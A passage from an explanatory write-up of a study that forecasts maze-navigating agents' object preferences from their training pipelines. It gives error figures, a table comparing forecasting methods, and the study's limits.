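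The researchers measured forecast errors with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for a perfect forecast. Suppose an agent reaches the first object in 70% of episodes, the second in 10% and neither in 20%. A forecast of 50%, 20% and 30% has an error of about 0.09, while a forecast of one-third for each outcome has an error of about 0.30.

To test the method on unfamiliar kinds of training, they fitted it to agents with one training stage, then used it to forecast the choices of agents with two. They also fitted it to agents trained without distractors and forecast the choices of those trained with them. The table compares the method with three alternatives. One treats both training stages as simultaneous, another uses only the last stage, and the third gives every outcome the same probability.

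| Fitted to | Tested on | Latent policy gradients | Ignoring the order of stages | Last stage only | Equal probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three-quarters of the pipelines | The other quarter | 0.1532 | 0.1554 | 0.2073 | 0.3679 |
| One stage | Two stages | 0.1851 | 0.2018 | 0.2644 | 0.3776 |
| No distractors | Distractors | 0.1535 | 0.1577 | 0.1900 | 0.3656 |

For the unfamiliar kinds of training, the method's errors were 51% and 58% lower than those of a forecast with equal probabilities. The comparison with the last stage alone confirms that earlier training affects later choices. The order of the stages mattered less, since ignoring it increased the errors only slightly.

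Brown and Young don't report the percentage of choices these forecasts got right, but they do report that the method predicted the preferred object for 87.71% of pairs, or 79.03% when they left out the probability of reaching neither object. These figures come from a model fitted to the same data, so they aren't directly comparable with the 89.73% for preference scores on held-out pairs.

Much of the remaining error may come from assuming that an object's value is the sum of separate values for its colour and shape. Under this assumption, simulating the training gave an error of 0.1513. On the same data, the error was still 0.1247 when the researchers fitted the values directly to each agent's choices.

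### How far the forecasts extend

These forecasts concern preferences between two objects in a maze, and whether a choice counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted. The agent trained on red crosses is predicted to usually go to the cross rather than the red object. This is fairly encouraging if the designers wanted it to seek crosses of any colour, but it is a failure if they wanted it to seek red objects.

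Brown and Young used one network architecture, one algorithm and one random seed per agent. In an earlier experiment with similar mazes, changing only the seed could reverse an agent's preference between colour and shape. A forecast based on the training pipeline would be the same for two such agents, so it would be wrong about one of them. It could be right on average, but the researchers would need to train several agents with each pipeline to find out.

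The study also did not vary the strength of any constraint. Every agent received the same reward for reaching its goal and the same penalty for each step, and none had a limit on collisions, energy or information. The setting τ controls how reliably the simulated agent pursues its goal. The researchers fitted it to behaviour, and it isn't a penalty weight that a designer could raise or lower.

In a further experiment, researchers could train agents with the same goals under several step penalties. If the matrix S fitted at one penalty also gave accurate forecasts at the others, the penalty would have little effect on which features the agents learned to prefer. If the forecasts got worse, they could see which entries of S had to change. For example, a heavier penalty might make agents rely more on colour, if colour is easier to recognise from across the maze.
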